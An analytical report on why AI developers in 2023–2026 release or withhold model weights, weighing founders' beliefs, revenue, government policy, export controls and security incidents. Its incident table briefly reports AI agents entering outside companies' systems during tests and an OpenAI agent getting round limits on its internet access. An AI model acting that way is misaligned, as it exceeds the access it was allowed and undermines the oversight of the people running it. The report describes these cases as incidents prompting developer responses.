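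Musk's record is harder to interpret. In November 2023 he told Fridman that he generally favoured open source, perhaps with a delay of about six months. The following February he sued OpenAI, partly for keeping its technology closed, and xAI released Grok-1 less than three weeks later. He would have looked foolish accusing a competitor of betraying openness if his own company had released nothing. In August 2025, when xAI released Grok 2.5, he promised Grok 3 in about six months, but that date passed without a release. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* stated in July 2026 that Musk's company planned to release the weights of the Grok line to support developers and researchers.

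xAI's practice of releasing old models matches Musk's stated principle, though the timing does not. The company lost little revenue by releasing them because by August 2025 customers were already paying for Grok 4. Musk and Amodei have both warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, but they have reached different conclusions about releasing weights. A company's posture depends both on whether its founder believes AI is dangerous and on whether the founder thinks the danger comes mainly from many people having the technology or from a few controlling it.

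### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the developers had to take public positions on the same letter. A group of companies published it on 24 July, while the US government was considering how to respond to Moonshot's Kimi K3, and asked the government not to restrict open-weight models. The companies conceded that open weights carry real risks, but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can examine, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

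Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the copy published at launch, has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM and Hugging Face. Microsoft's later copy (2026) has more than 270 as of 3 August. On 27 July Nvidia also announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members share open tools for defending computer systems. The alliance had more than 120 members by early August, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

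| Developer | Signed the letter | On the alliance's founding list |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | At launch | No |
| Mistral | At launch | Yes |
| OpenAI | Later | No |
| Google | Later | No |
| xAI | Later, through SpaceX, its parent | Yes, as SpaceXAI |
| Anthropic | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | No | No |

The three Chinese companies' absence from the letter is weak evidence of their beliefs, since the letter is about American leadership. HotHardware reported that Altman had praised the campaign before OpenAI signed. Shivam noted that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported it by pointing to more than 300 million downloads of Gemma.

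Signing did not commit anyone to releasing anything, and OpenAI and Google continued to withhold the weights of their best models. Joining the alliance required more, because members were contributing code and security tools. But the membership list is a poor measure of belief in openness, because Meta and Google have both released open models and neither was on it.

Anthropic's absence from the letter is more informative because it stood out. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as the only frontier developer that declined to sign, and reported strained relations with developers, policymakers and partners. Three days after the letter appeared, Anthropic published a reply by Amodei. He largely accepted the letter's points about access, competition and customers' control, but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide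 access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he argued that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a dangerous virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

That was largely the position he had taken in 2023. Over those three years Anthropic grew from a small start-up into a company valued at $965 billion, so its finances changed far more than its chief executive's stated view did.

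### Whether safety talk protects revenue

Sceptics have a simpler explanation for that consistency. They say free models threaten Anthropic's sales, so it has a commercial reason to warn about them. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, was among those who accused the company of lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* made a similar point about the letter's first list, which lacked the three closed-model leaders that stood to gain most from a crackdown.

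Open models threaten closed developers' revenue. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Revolut, a financial company, cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) cites an estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the money. Closed developers collect most of the rest.

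Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter. He argues that the power to cut off a user, which Amodei stressed to the Senate, protects less than it seems to. That power exists only in the contract between a developer and its customers, and the attackers Amodei fears were never customers. He also notes that the loudest safety arguments came at about the time models became cheap and competition moved to the software built around them. He treats this timing as a sign of the incentives involved, without alleging a conspiracy.

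Both arguments are weaker than they look. Some attackers have been customers, whom a company can cut off. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that a state-linked group had used Claude for spying. On timing, Krikorian himself traces the dispute to Amodei's 2023 testimony, when Llama 2 was only a week old and good free models that could replace Claude at a fraction of the price were still some way off. OpenAI had expressed similar fears in 2019, when Amodei worked there and it had nothing to sell. The safety argument therefore came before the commercial threat, though commercial interest may well have made people argue it more loudly since.

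Google's and OpenAI's decisions to sign also count against the simplest version of the charge. Axios notes that all three companies depend on selling access to closed models, so fear of losing sales should have kept all three away. Belief may explain why Anthropic acted differently from the other two. Another possible explanation is that Google and OpenAI have their own open-weight model families and Anthropic does not, so they had something to lose from a crackdown and could sign easily.

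Amodei answered the charge by saying that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping a hostile government or a terrorist. This is a real concession, since such a ban would have forced companies like Revolut to look for a closed model again. However, he published this answer after the accusation had spread and dozens of large companies had opposed restrictions, when supporting a ban would have been unpopular and perhaps futile.

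He did support three other measures:

- tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China
- action against industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The first two would slow some of Anthropic's competitors, and the second would also protect its product directly. The third applies to Anthropic too, but it could weigh more heavily on open models if testers mark them down because their safeguards are easy to remove. Amodei wrote that testing should determine whether open models are riskier. By November, Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, had said that open weights carry "more risk by definition", which partly answers that question before any testing.

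Nvidia, whose chief executive fronted the campaign, also has a financial motive, since it stands to sell more chips (Shepard, 2026). If a financial motive disqualifies Anthropic's argument about danger, it also disqualifies Nvidia's argument about defence. Such motives are a reason to look for independent evidence on both claims, but they do not show that either company is insincere.

Anthropic talks about danger more than its main competitor, OpenAI. A Financial Times analysis, republished in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that about 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic or Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. Critics said those warnings helped bring about a US ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models that June. If they are right, the warnings lost Anthropic sales.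 That would be evidence against the view that they were a sales strategy, though the company may have misjudged how the government would react.

Employees of other frontier developers share this concern. On 28 July, employees of frontier developers published another letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the means to pace AI development deliberately. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios reported that staff from Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed. If hiring had sorted worried researchers into closed companies and unworried ones into open companies, Meta's staff should have been less likely to sign. Counting the signatories from each company would test this better than noting that some signed.

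### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its safety policy to pause the training of more powerful models if its protections could not keep up. It dropped that promise in a new version of the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This event is hard to explain by imprinting. The promise was public, safety-minded staff had presumably joined partly because of it, and the founders who made it were still in charge. Every condition that should preserve a founding commitment was present, yet competition overrode the promise in under two and a half years.

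A defender of this explanation can reply that the founders held another belief more firmly. Anthropic has argued from the start that careful developers need to be at the frontier to study the strongest models and to influence how others behave, and a pause that handed the lead to a less careful company would defeat both purposes. This argument is reasonable, and Amodei and his colleagues may have believed it. But the same belief can justify making the promise and withdrawing it, so an observer in 2023 could not have known from the belief alone which to expect.

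Anthropic did hold to a position that cost it a large customer that same month. Axios reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic's leaders accepted that loss but not the risk of falling behind. The loss may even have had some commercial benefit, because Axios credits the company's caution with helping to establish its lead, and businesses were still paying its high prices.

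Anthropic has always kept Claude's weights private, and neither decision concerned them. Publishing them would violate Amodei's stated beliefs and destroy much of the company's income, so keeping them private has never forced its founders to choose between belief and income. Liang has had to choose, because each release lets other companies sell DeepSeek's models, and he has kept releasing them.

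## The government explanation

Liang and Amodei also answer to different governments. China's leader has publicly encouraged companies to share AI openly, while American officials have spent years trying to keep China from getting advanced AI. The government explanation is that a developer's home government determines its posture on security and openness, and the founders' beliefs matter only within the limits that government allows.

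A state can influence a developer through rules about who may receive a model or how its owner must guard it. As a customer, it can also attach conditions to what it buys. Its rivalry with another state may matter even without an order, because export controls and distrust change what a company gains by publishing. The best evidence for this explanation is that in December 2026 all five American developers kept their strongest models closed, while two of the three Chinese developers released theirs.

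### American rules

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. One commitment was to protect model weights, but only unreleased ones, so Meta, which had published Llama 2 three days earlier, could sign without changing its release policy. When Wang and colleagues later scored the companies on this commitment, OpenAI and Anthropic scored far higher than Meta. The government's request may have led some companies to do or disclose more, but it cannot explain why they differed, because they all made the same promise.

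In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report how they protected the weights of any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train. He also asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights. In July 2024, the department recommended monitoring rather than restricting them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration had also issued an export rule that was the first to require a licence to send certain model weights abroad. It covered closed models above the same 10²⁶ threshold, except those trained with less computing power than the largest published model. Published weights were exempt, so a company would have needed a licence to put a closed model in some foreign data centres but not to publish its weights for anyone to download. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in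 May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes. There is no sign that any of the nine developers changed a release because of the rule.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. According to State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*, the plan described open-weight models as strategically valuable for innovation, academic research and worldwide adoption. It left developers to decide whether to release them. OpenAI released gpt-oss two weeks later, but it had announced an open model in March. Meta became less open. A week after the government endorsed open models, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, and the company launched a closed flagship the following April.

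State of AI predicted that a major developer would move back towards openness to win over the administration. To meet the prediction, the developer had to release a model at or near the frontier and explicitly justify the release by American competitiveness. The announcement of Muse Spark Open comes close, since Meta advertised the model as the most capable American open-weight release and Zuckerberg had argued in August that the United States should lead in open models. But a company can easily use patriotic language whatever its motives. Meta also put a stronger model on sale before making the older one free, which fits the commercial explanation at least as well.

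The US government intervened more directly in June 2026, when it banned foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. The ban shows that a state can override a developer's choice of customers. But Anthropic had already limited Mythos to selected organisations in April, so the ban did not set the direction of the company's policy.

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test frontier models before release. The main House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers of the most capable models publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. These duties would depend on what a system can do (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Politico reported that one of the bill's two authors was reworking it and might proceed without the other (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues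 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senate negotiators wanted to go further and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). California already requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it leaves them free to release those weights, as the White House did in 2023.

Congress also advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act in September. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) summarised it as promoting American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called this a double standard. Both accounts describe measures to encourage the use of open models, but neither mentions any duty on companies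 to release them.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a more direct way to change developers' incentives. According to the paper, American open releases are voluntary and irregular, partly because developers fear distillation. The same companies want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft. The paper recommends granting the exemption only to companies that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent safety tests. Supporters of open models felt this bargain was needed, which suggests that official encouragement had not been enough.

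### Europe's relief for open models

The European Union offers developers a legal advantage for openness, the exemption from some documentation duties in its AI Act. Qiu and colleagues used their model to ask when such relief would change a developer's choice. In the model, a regulator sets a threshold θ, the lowest level of openness that counts as open source, and a penalty p, the extra cost to developers that fall below it. The developer's costs are

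α₀ω + cα₁(1 − ω) + p, with p charged only if ω < θ

where ω is openness, α₀ the model's initial performance, α₁ its performance after another company has adapted it, and c the cost of running it. The first two terms are the costs of release and of hosting. The other company's best choice is to raise performance to

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) ÷ 2

where δ is the share of revenue the developer can claim through access fees.

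The table applies these formulas to invented values: δ = 0.5, c = 0.1, a reputation gain from openness of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.6. It assigns paid access an openness of 0.1 and keeps δ fixed, although Qiu and colleagues let the two companies bargain over it.

| | Weak model (α₀ = 0.1) | Strong model (α₀ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit from paid access, before any penalty | 0.038 | 0.290 |
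| Developer's profit if it meets the open-source threshold | 0.030 | −0.258 |
| Penalty that would make openness the better of the two | 0.008 | 0.548 |
| Penalty that would wipe out the profit from paid access | 0.038 | 0.290 |

A very small penalty persuades the developer of the weak model to open it, but no penalty, however large, persuades the developer of the strong one. Once the penalty passes 0.290, that developer loses money whether the model is open or closed and does better to withdraw it. This result assumes that the cost of a responsible open release rises in step with performance, which may be too pessimistic. Still, it suggests that legal relief mostly affects models their owners had little reason to protect.

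The Act itself gives even less encouragement to release the most capable models openly, because its relief does not extend to models it classes as posing systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. Developers of those models must test and secure them whether or not they publish the weights. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act, however, lets signatories skip its security commitment for a model weaker than one anyone can already download, so one company's open release can reduce the security the code requires of another.

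Mistral, the only European company among the nine, offers a small test of whether government policy shaped companies' choices. EU governments endorsed the Act, which included relief for open models, on 2 February 2024, and Mistral launched its first closed flagship later that month. The relief had not yet taken effect, and it would have done little for a company that wanted to charge businesses for its best model. The French government had pressed for lighter rules on such models during the negotiations, and Mistral had lobbied for them, so some of the influence ran from the company to the state.

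### Why Chinese developers publish weights

According to Krikorian, the United States relies on control to keep its lead, while China relies on spreading its technology. The American record is less consistent than that, but Chinese developers have spread their technology. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists what they gained. DeepSeek's example showed start-ups that an open release attracts investors and talent, and cheap models put pressure on American companies' prices.

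Rivalry with the United States affects Chinese developers' openness by limiting their supply of chips. A developer with too few chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model. If it publishes the weights, foreign companies can serve the model on their own chips, though they also keep the fees. American export controls have worsened this shortage since October 2022. ChinaTalk reports that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold in the American export rule. Lau and colleagues add that by May 2026 the US government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

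A chip shortage explains Moonshot's and DeepSeek's choices better than Alibaba's, because Alibaba keeps its largest models closed. That difference is consistent with the explanation, since Alibaba runs a large cloud service and can probably serve more of its own customers. The timing is harder to explain, because Moonshot operated under the same controls for more than two years before it released the weights of K2 in July 2025. The shortage may have made publication attractive without causing the company to change its approach.

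Distrust of Chinese apps is another reason for Chinese developers to publish their models' weights. After R1 appeared in January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices. People who run the downloaded weights on their own servers don't have to send any data to China, so Chinese models have been adopted in places where a Chinese app might not be welcome. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model in March 2026 with support from Japan's national AI programme, and its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model uses Qwen.

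Some worries remain even when users download the weights. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were easier to manipulate than American ones, and in which several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. The effect of distrust on developers is an inference. Distrust would give them a good reason to publish, but in 2024 Liang explained DeepSeek's policy in terms of culture and recruitment and did not mention distrust.

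Chinese state policy is easier to document than its effect. The government's 2017 AI plan called for open source and openness, years before anyone used the term "open source" for language models. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that China should encourage open source and openness, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Shanghai-based organisation for AI cooperation. Webster warns against reading this as unconditional support. Xi next said in the same speech that AI must remain secure and controllable, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that China's planning ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems.

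No public document orders DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot to release weights. DeepSeek had been publishing them for more than a year when Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting in January 2025, on the day it released R1. Official attention seems to have followed DeepSeek's success rather than caused its policy. It is safe to infer only that the government has allowed the releases. Webster argues that Beijing could have stopped any of the big ones and must have considered their risks acceptable. He doubts that officials fear dissidents armed with open models, because China already monitors its internet closely. He thinks hacking is more likely to change their minds about open releases.

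Some Chinese developers reportedly guard their employees more closely than their models. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. Shortly before, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, for fear they might reveal secrets or be detained. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

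If the reports are accurate, DeepSeek published its weights while taking a precaution that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place at the fourth of their five levels for protecting methods. The two policies are compatible, because a published model cannot be stolen but the engineers who made it still know what the company will try next. The reports do not show who wanted the restrictions. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to keep its engineers away from rivals, and the authorities had their own reason to keep them in the country.

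### Signs of control in Beijing

In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed limiting overseas access to the country's best models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The report, based on unnamed sources, linked the officials' concern partly to Anthropic's Mythos. Xi gave his speech in favour of open source nine days after the report appeared.

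Firmer evidence came on 16 October, when China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies would need a licence to export the weights and certain unpublished methods of any large model that met one of three conditions. The table is based on ChinaTalk's reading of the draft.

| Condition | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
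|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ training operations | None |
| At least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| "Global leading" ability, meaning the world's top ten on a recognised measure | Unclear, because rankings disagree and the draft names no ranking body |

The size condition matters most for now, because Chinese companies favour very large models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time and so take less computing power to train than their size suggests. Moonshot is the most exposed of the three Chinese developers in this comparison, since it publishes the weights of its largest models, while DeepSeek has yet to exceed two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk points out that companies could avoid the condition by building slightly smaller models. They could also hurry to publish before the rules become final, because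 the draft does not cover technology that is already public, so the export control could briefly increase open releases.

Other parts of the draft restrict exports according to training data or use. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a law firm founded in Beijing, explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* that the government would prohibit exports of large models trained on what Chinese law calls "core" data. It would require licences for those trained on "important" data, with exceptions, including one for models in which such data make up no more than 0.1% of the total. The restriction could apply even if the data never left China. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists tools for generating and disguising malicious code among the proposed prohibitions.

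None of this yet prohibits a company from publishing weights. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal, although the consultation had closed in mid-November. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), the commerce ministry said the controls would not cover access to models through websites, apps and paid interfaces. Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that the ministry plans automatic licences for open-source releases, though companies cannot rely on them until the final rules appear.

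One part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including licences that let foreigners use a model's weights. Six days later, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so now. The evidence fits that reading, because the government now requires notice of releases that it previously just allowed. This gives it more power but has not yet changed what developers publish.

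Developers may already be adjusting the models themselves. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are worse at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest flagship, but it had kept its largest models closed before the draft existed, so this is weaker evidence of a response to the draft. Moonshot's case is more informative because it reduced the attacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro and still released the weights in November, a month after the draft appeared. If the government influenced that release, it changed the model's abilities but not Moonshot's decision to release the weights. Fear of what hackers might do with the model could have had the same effect, and Tencent's chief AI scientist gave a similar reason in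 November.

### Defence contracts

Governments also influence developers by buying from them. In June 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded contracts of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI each. The department has not published the full terms, but its general rules require cloud services that handle secret information to run on separate networks, with staff who have security clearances. These rules protect the government's data and the copy of the model that processes it. A developer could meet them at one guarded site without changing who has access to the weights in its research offices.

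If the contracts had made developers more secretive, security should have tightened afterwards. The public dates mostly point the other way.

| Developer | Contract | Reported security change | Weights released soon after the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2025 | Staff restrictions reported in July 2025, after tightening that began earlier | gpt-oss, August 2025 |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Stronger protections in May 2025 | None |
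| Google | July 2025 | Delays to research papers reported in April 2025 | None that differed from its usual practice |
| xAI | July 2025 | None reported | Grok 2.5, August 2025 |

The evidence does not clearly show that developers tightened security in anticipation of government contracts. Anthropic was dealing with the state well before its contract, having offered Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies with Palantir and Amazon since November 2024. But the protections it adopted in May 2025 were already set out in its safety policy of September 2023, more than a year before that partnership. OpenAI's case is harder to judge, because its restrictions came to light only weeks after its contract. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sped up an existing clampdown after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, which suggests that it feared a competitor.

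The August 2025 releases are better evidence than the security measures because their dates are certain. OpenAI and xAI each published model weights within about two months of signing defence contracts, so their defence customer evidently did not require them to keep all their models closed.

Meta had already used open weights to reach the same customer. Its licence terms banned military uses of Llama, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. The exception let Meta answer the charge that it was arming a rival, since American forces could now use Llama too, but it did not change who could download the model.

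### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The clearest conflict between a developer and its government was over control of a model rather than secrecy. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be able to put technology it had bought to any lawful use, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). When talks failed in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and barred military contractors from dealing with it.

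Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had invoked two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the first designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two to one. The dissenting judge thought that a contractor's honest enforcement of its own restrictions was not the kind of risk the law was meant to cover, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

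The majority's reasoning bears on openness, although the case was not about it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its actions mattered more. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the Pentagon's version after delivery, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

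A common argument for closed models is that the developer can cut off abusers. The same control lets the developer stop a model from doing what a military buyer wants, whereas an army that holds the weights can run the model without the developer and train away its refusals. On this reasoning, defence purchasing favours a supplier that hands over its weights, whether to everyone or under contract to the buyer alone. It also requires strict security around whatever the buyer does with them. These demands pull developers in different directions, which may be why the contracts of 2025 had so little visible effect on their postures.

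The dispute also shows that a developer can keep its posture under strong pressure from a customer. Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million and its business with other defence suppliers, but it did not offer to publish Claude's weights.

### One state, several postures

The main objection to the government explanation is that companies from the same country behave differently. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are all under US jurisdiction, yet only Anthropic has never released the weights of a language model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are all subject to Chinese law, but Alibaba keeps its largest models closed while the other two publish their best ones.

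It is plausible that a government sets limits and companies choose their own positions within them, but this leaves the differences inside each country to the other explanations. Differences in how each government treated its companies came too late to have caused Anthropic's or Alibaba's policy. Washington blacklisted Anthropic alone among American developers, but Anthropic had kept its weights private for years before its dispute with the Pentagon. Beijing did not invite every developer to the reported talks in July, but Alibaba had kept its largest models closed before then.

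The contrast between countries survives this objection, but it rests on very few cases, since the nine developers come from only three countries and Mistral is the only one from its country. Chinese developers also have weaker models, fewer chips and fewer paying customers abroad than American ones, so comparing countries cannot show whether their choices reflect the government's wishes or what any company in that position would do. American policy, at least, has changed over time, from reporting duties and an export rule to official support for open weights, and later to a ban on foreign access to some closed models. Anthropic kept its weights private throughout, and Meta changed direction more than once while official support for open weights lasted.

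Beijing's draft rules could provide a better test, because they require companies to get permission above a certain model size, and Moonshot has already built a model that exceeds it. If the final rules keep the automatic licences and Moonshot goes on publishing, that will be little evidence of who sets its posture. If the ministry refuses a licence and Moonshot sells its next model as a closed service, it will be hard to dispute that the refusal caused the change.

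## The threat explanation

A licence refusal would force Moonshot to change, whereas the threat explanation covers changes developers make without an order, because someone has harmed them or because they expect harm. A company lets fewer people see its remaining secrets after a hacker steals one, or adds protections before selling a model it expects to help people build weapons or break into computers. On this view, developers differ because they have suffered different losses or foresee different dangers, and they change their postures when new ones appear.

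An incident has a date, so outsiders can check whether the company changed afterwards, how long the change took and whether the company had already planned it. It is harder to check whether a company acted on a danger it foresaw, because there is no such date and any company can claim in hindsight to have foreseen one. The best evidence is a commitment from before the danger arrived, in which the company named an ability it feared and the protections it would add.

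### Incidents and responses

The table lists seven incidents since 2023. Several of the delays are upper limits, because the companies announced their responses without giving start dates.

| Date | Harm | Developer's response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A hacker copied design details from OpenAI's staff forum | Fixed the flaw and told staff and the board | A few months at most |
| Mar 2023 | Meta's LLaMA weights spread online | Sent takedown requests, then let anyone download Llama 2 | Four and a half months until Llama 2 |
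| Jan 2025 | OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had copied its models through distillation | Sped up limits on staff access and added safeguards against copying | Under six months |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude | Tightened account checks and shared warning signs with other developers | Unknown, as Anthropic announced both together |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI's agents entered an outside company's systems during a test | Paused some training for two weeks | Up to four weeks after OpenAI traced the cause |
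| Jul 2026 | Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests | Halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training | Up to a month after the disclosure |
| Sep 2026 | An OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access | Paused training and tool use for its strongest models | Up to five days |

### Meta after the LLaMA leak

Meta had restricted LLaMA because an earlier release had gone badly. In November 2022 it released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, with open weights. Scientists found that it cited research papers that did not exist and wrote about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut the demonstration down after three days. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the backlash made Meta cautious. When Meta announced LLaMA three months later, researchers had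 to apply for the weights, and there was no commercial licence. LeCun explained that the last time Meta had made a model available to everyone, people had thrown "vitriol" at the company. Up to this point, Meta's behaviour fits the threat explanation well.

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and the weights leaked on 3 March, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that LLaMA immediately became the most powerful language model the public could download. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to ordinary people but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that each widely distributed model raised the chance that someone would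 discover a dangerous ability. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the file, but a spokesperson defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

Members of Congress also criticized Meta. In a letter of 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley accused the company of doing little to stop LLaMA from helping criminals (U.S. Senate, 2023). They said ChatGPT had refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and begs for money, but LLaMA had written it. They also asked whether the leak had led Meta to change its policy on sharing models. On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

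Meta became more open after the leak partly because the leak showed how many people wanted the model. Developers and companies wrote to Zuckerberg, LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, asking Meta to release the next version openly. Goldman describes weekly calls at which Meta's leaders debated whether to do so. Opponents warned that customers used to a free product might never pay for one, and that Meta could face legal trouble if someone used the model for hacking. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's research laboratory, argued for release. Besides the commercial reasons, they could point out that the application process had kept the weights private for only a week. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, compared that process to Swiss cheese.

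Meta might have opened Llama 2 without the leak. GZERO Media reports that LeCun proposed an open release in early 2023, when Meta felt left behind by ChatGPT, and that its lawyers warned against it. Fortune (2023) reported within a week of the leak that Meta would not abandon its open research practices. Meta was therefore already leaning towards openness, but its leaders were still arguing in the early summer, and the messages that set off their weekly calls came from people who wanted open access to the leaked model. The leak probably affected Llama 2's timing and commercial terms more than Meta's general direction.

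Meta's response to the LLaMA leak is a counterexample to the rule that harm makes developers restrict access. Galactica and LLaMA both brought Meta public criticism, and it restricted access after the first but widened it after the second. A defender of the rule can reply that the leak did Meta little harm, because Meta had not been selling LLaMA and the actual misuse the senators could cite was modest, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. That is a fair reply, but it means that the harm of a leak depends on whether the company sells the model, so the business model is part of the explanation.

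The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reports that after the leak, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended open releases because current systems had limited abilities. He accepted that Meta would have to reconsider if AI reached superintelligence. He repeated this condition in his July 2025 letter but never gave a test for it, so outsiders could not tell when Meta had reached that point.

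### OpenAI's stolen and copied secrets

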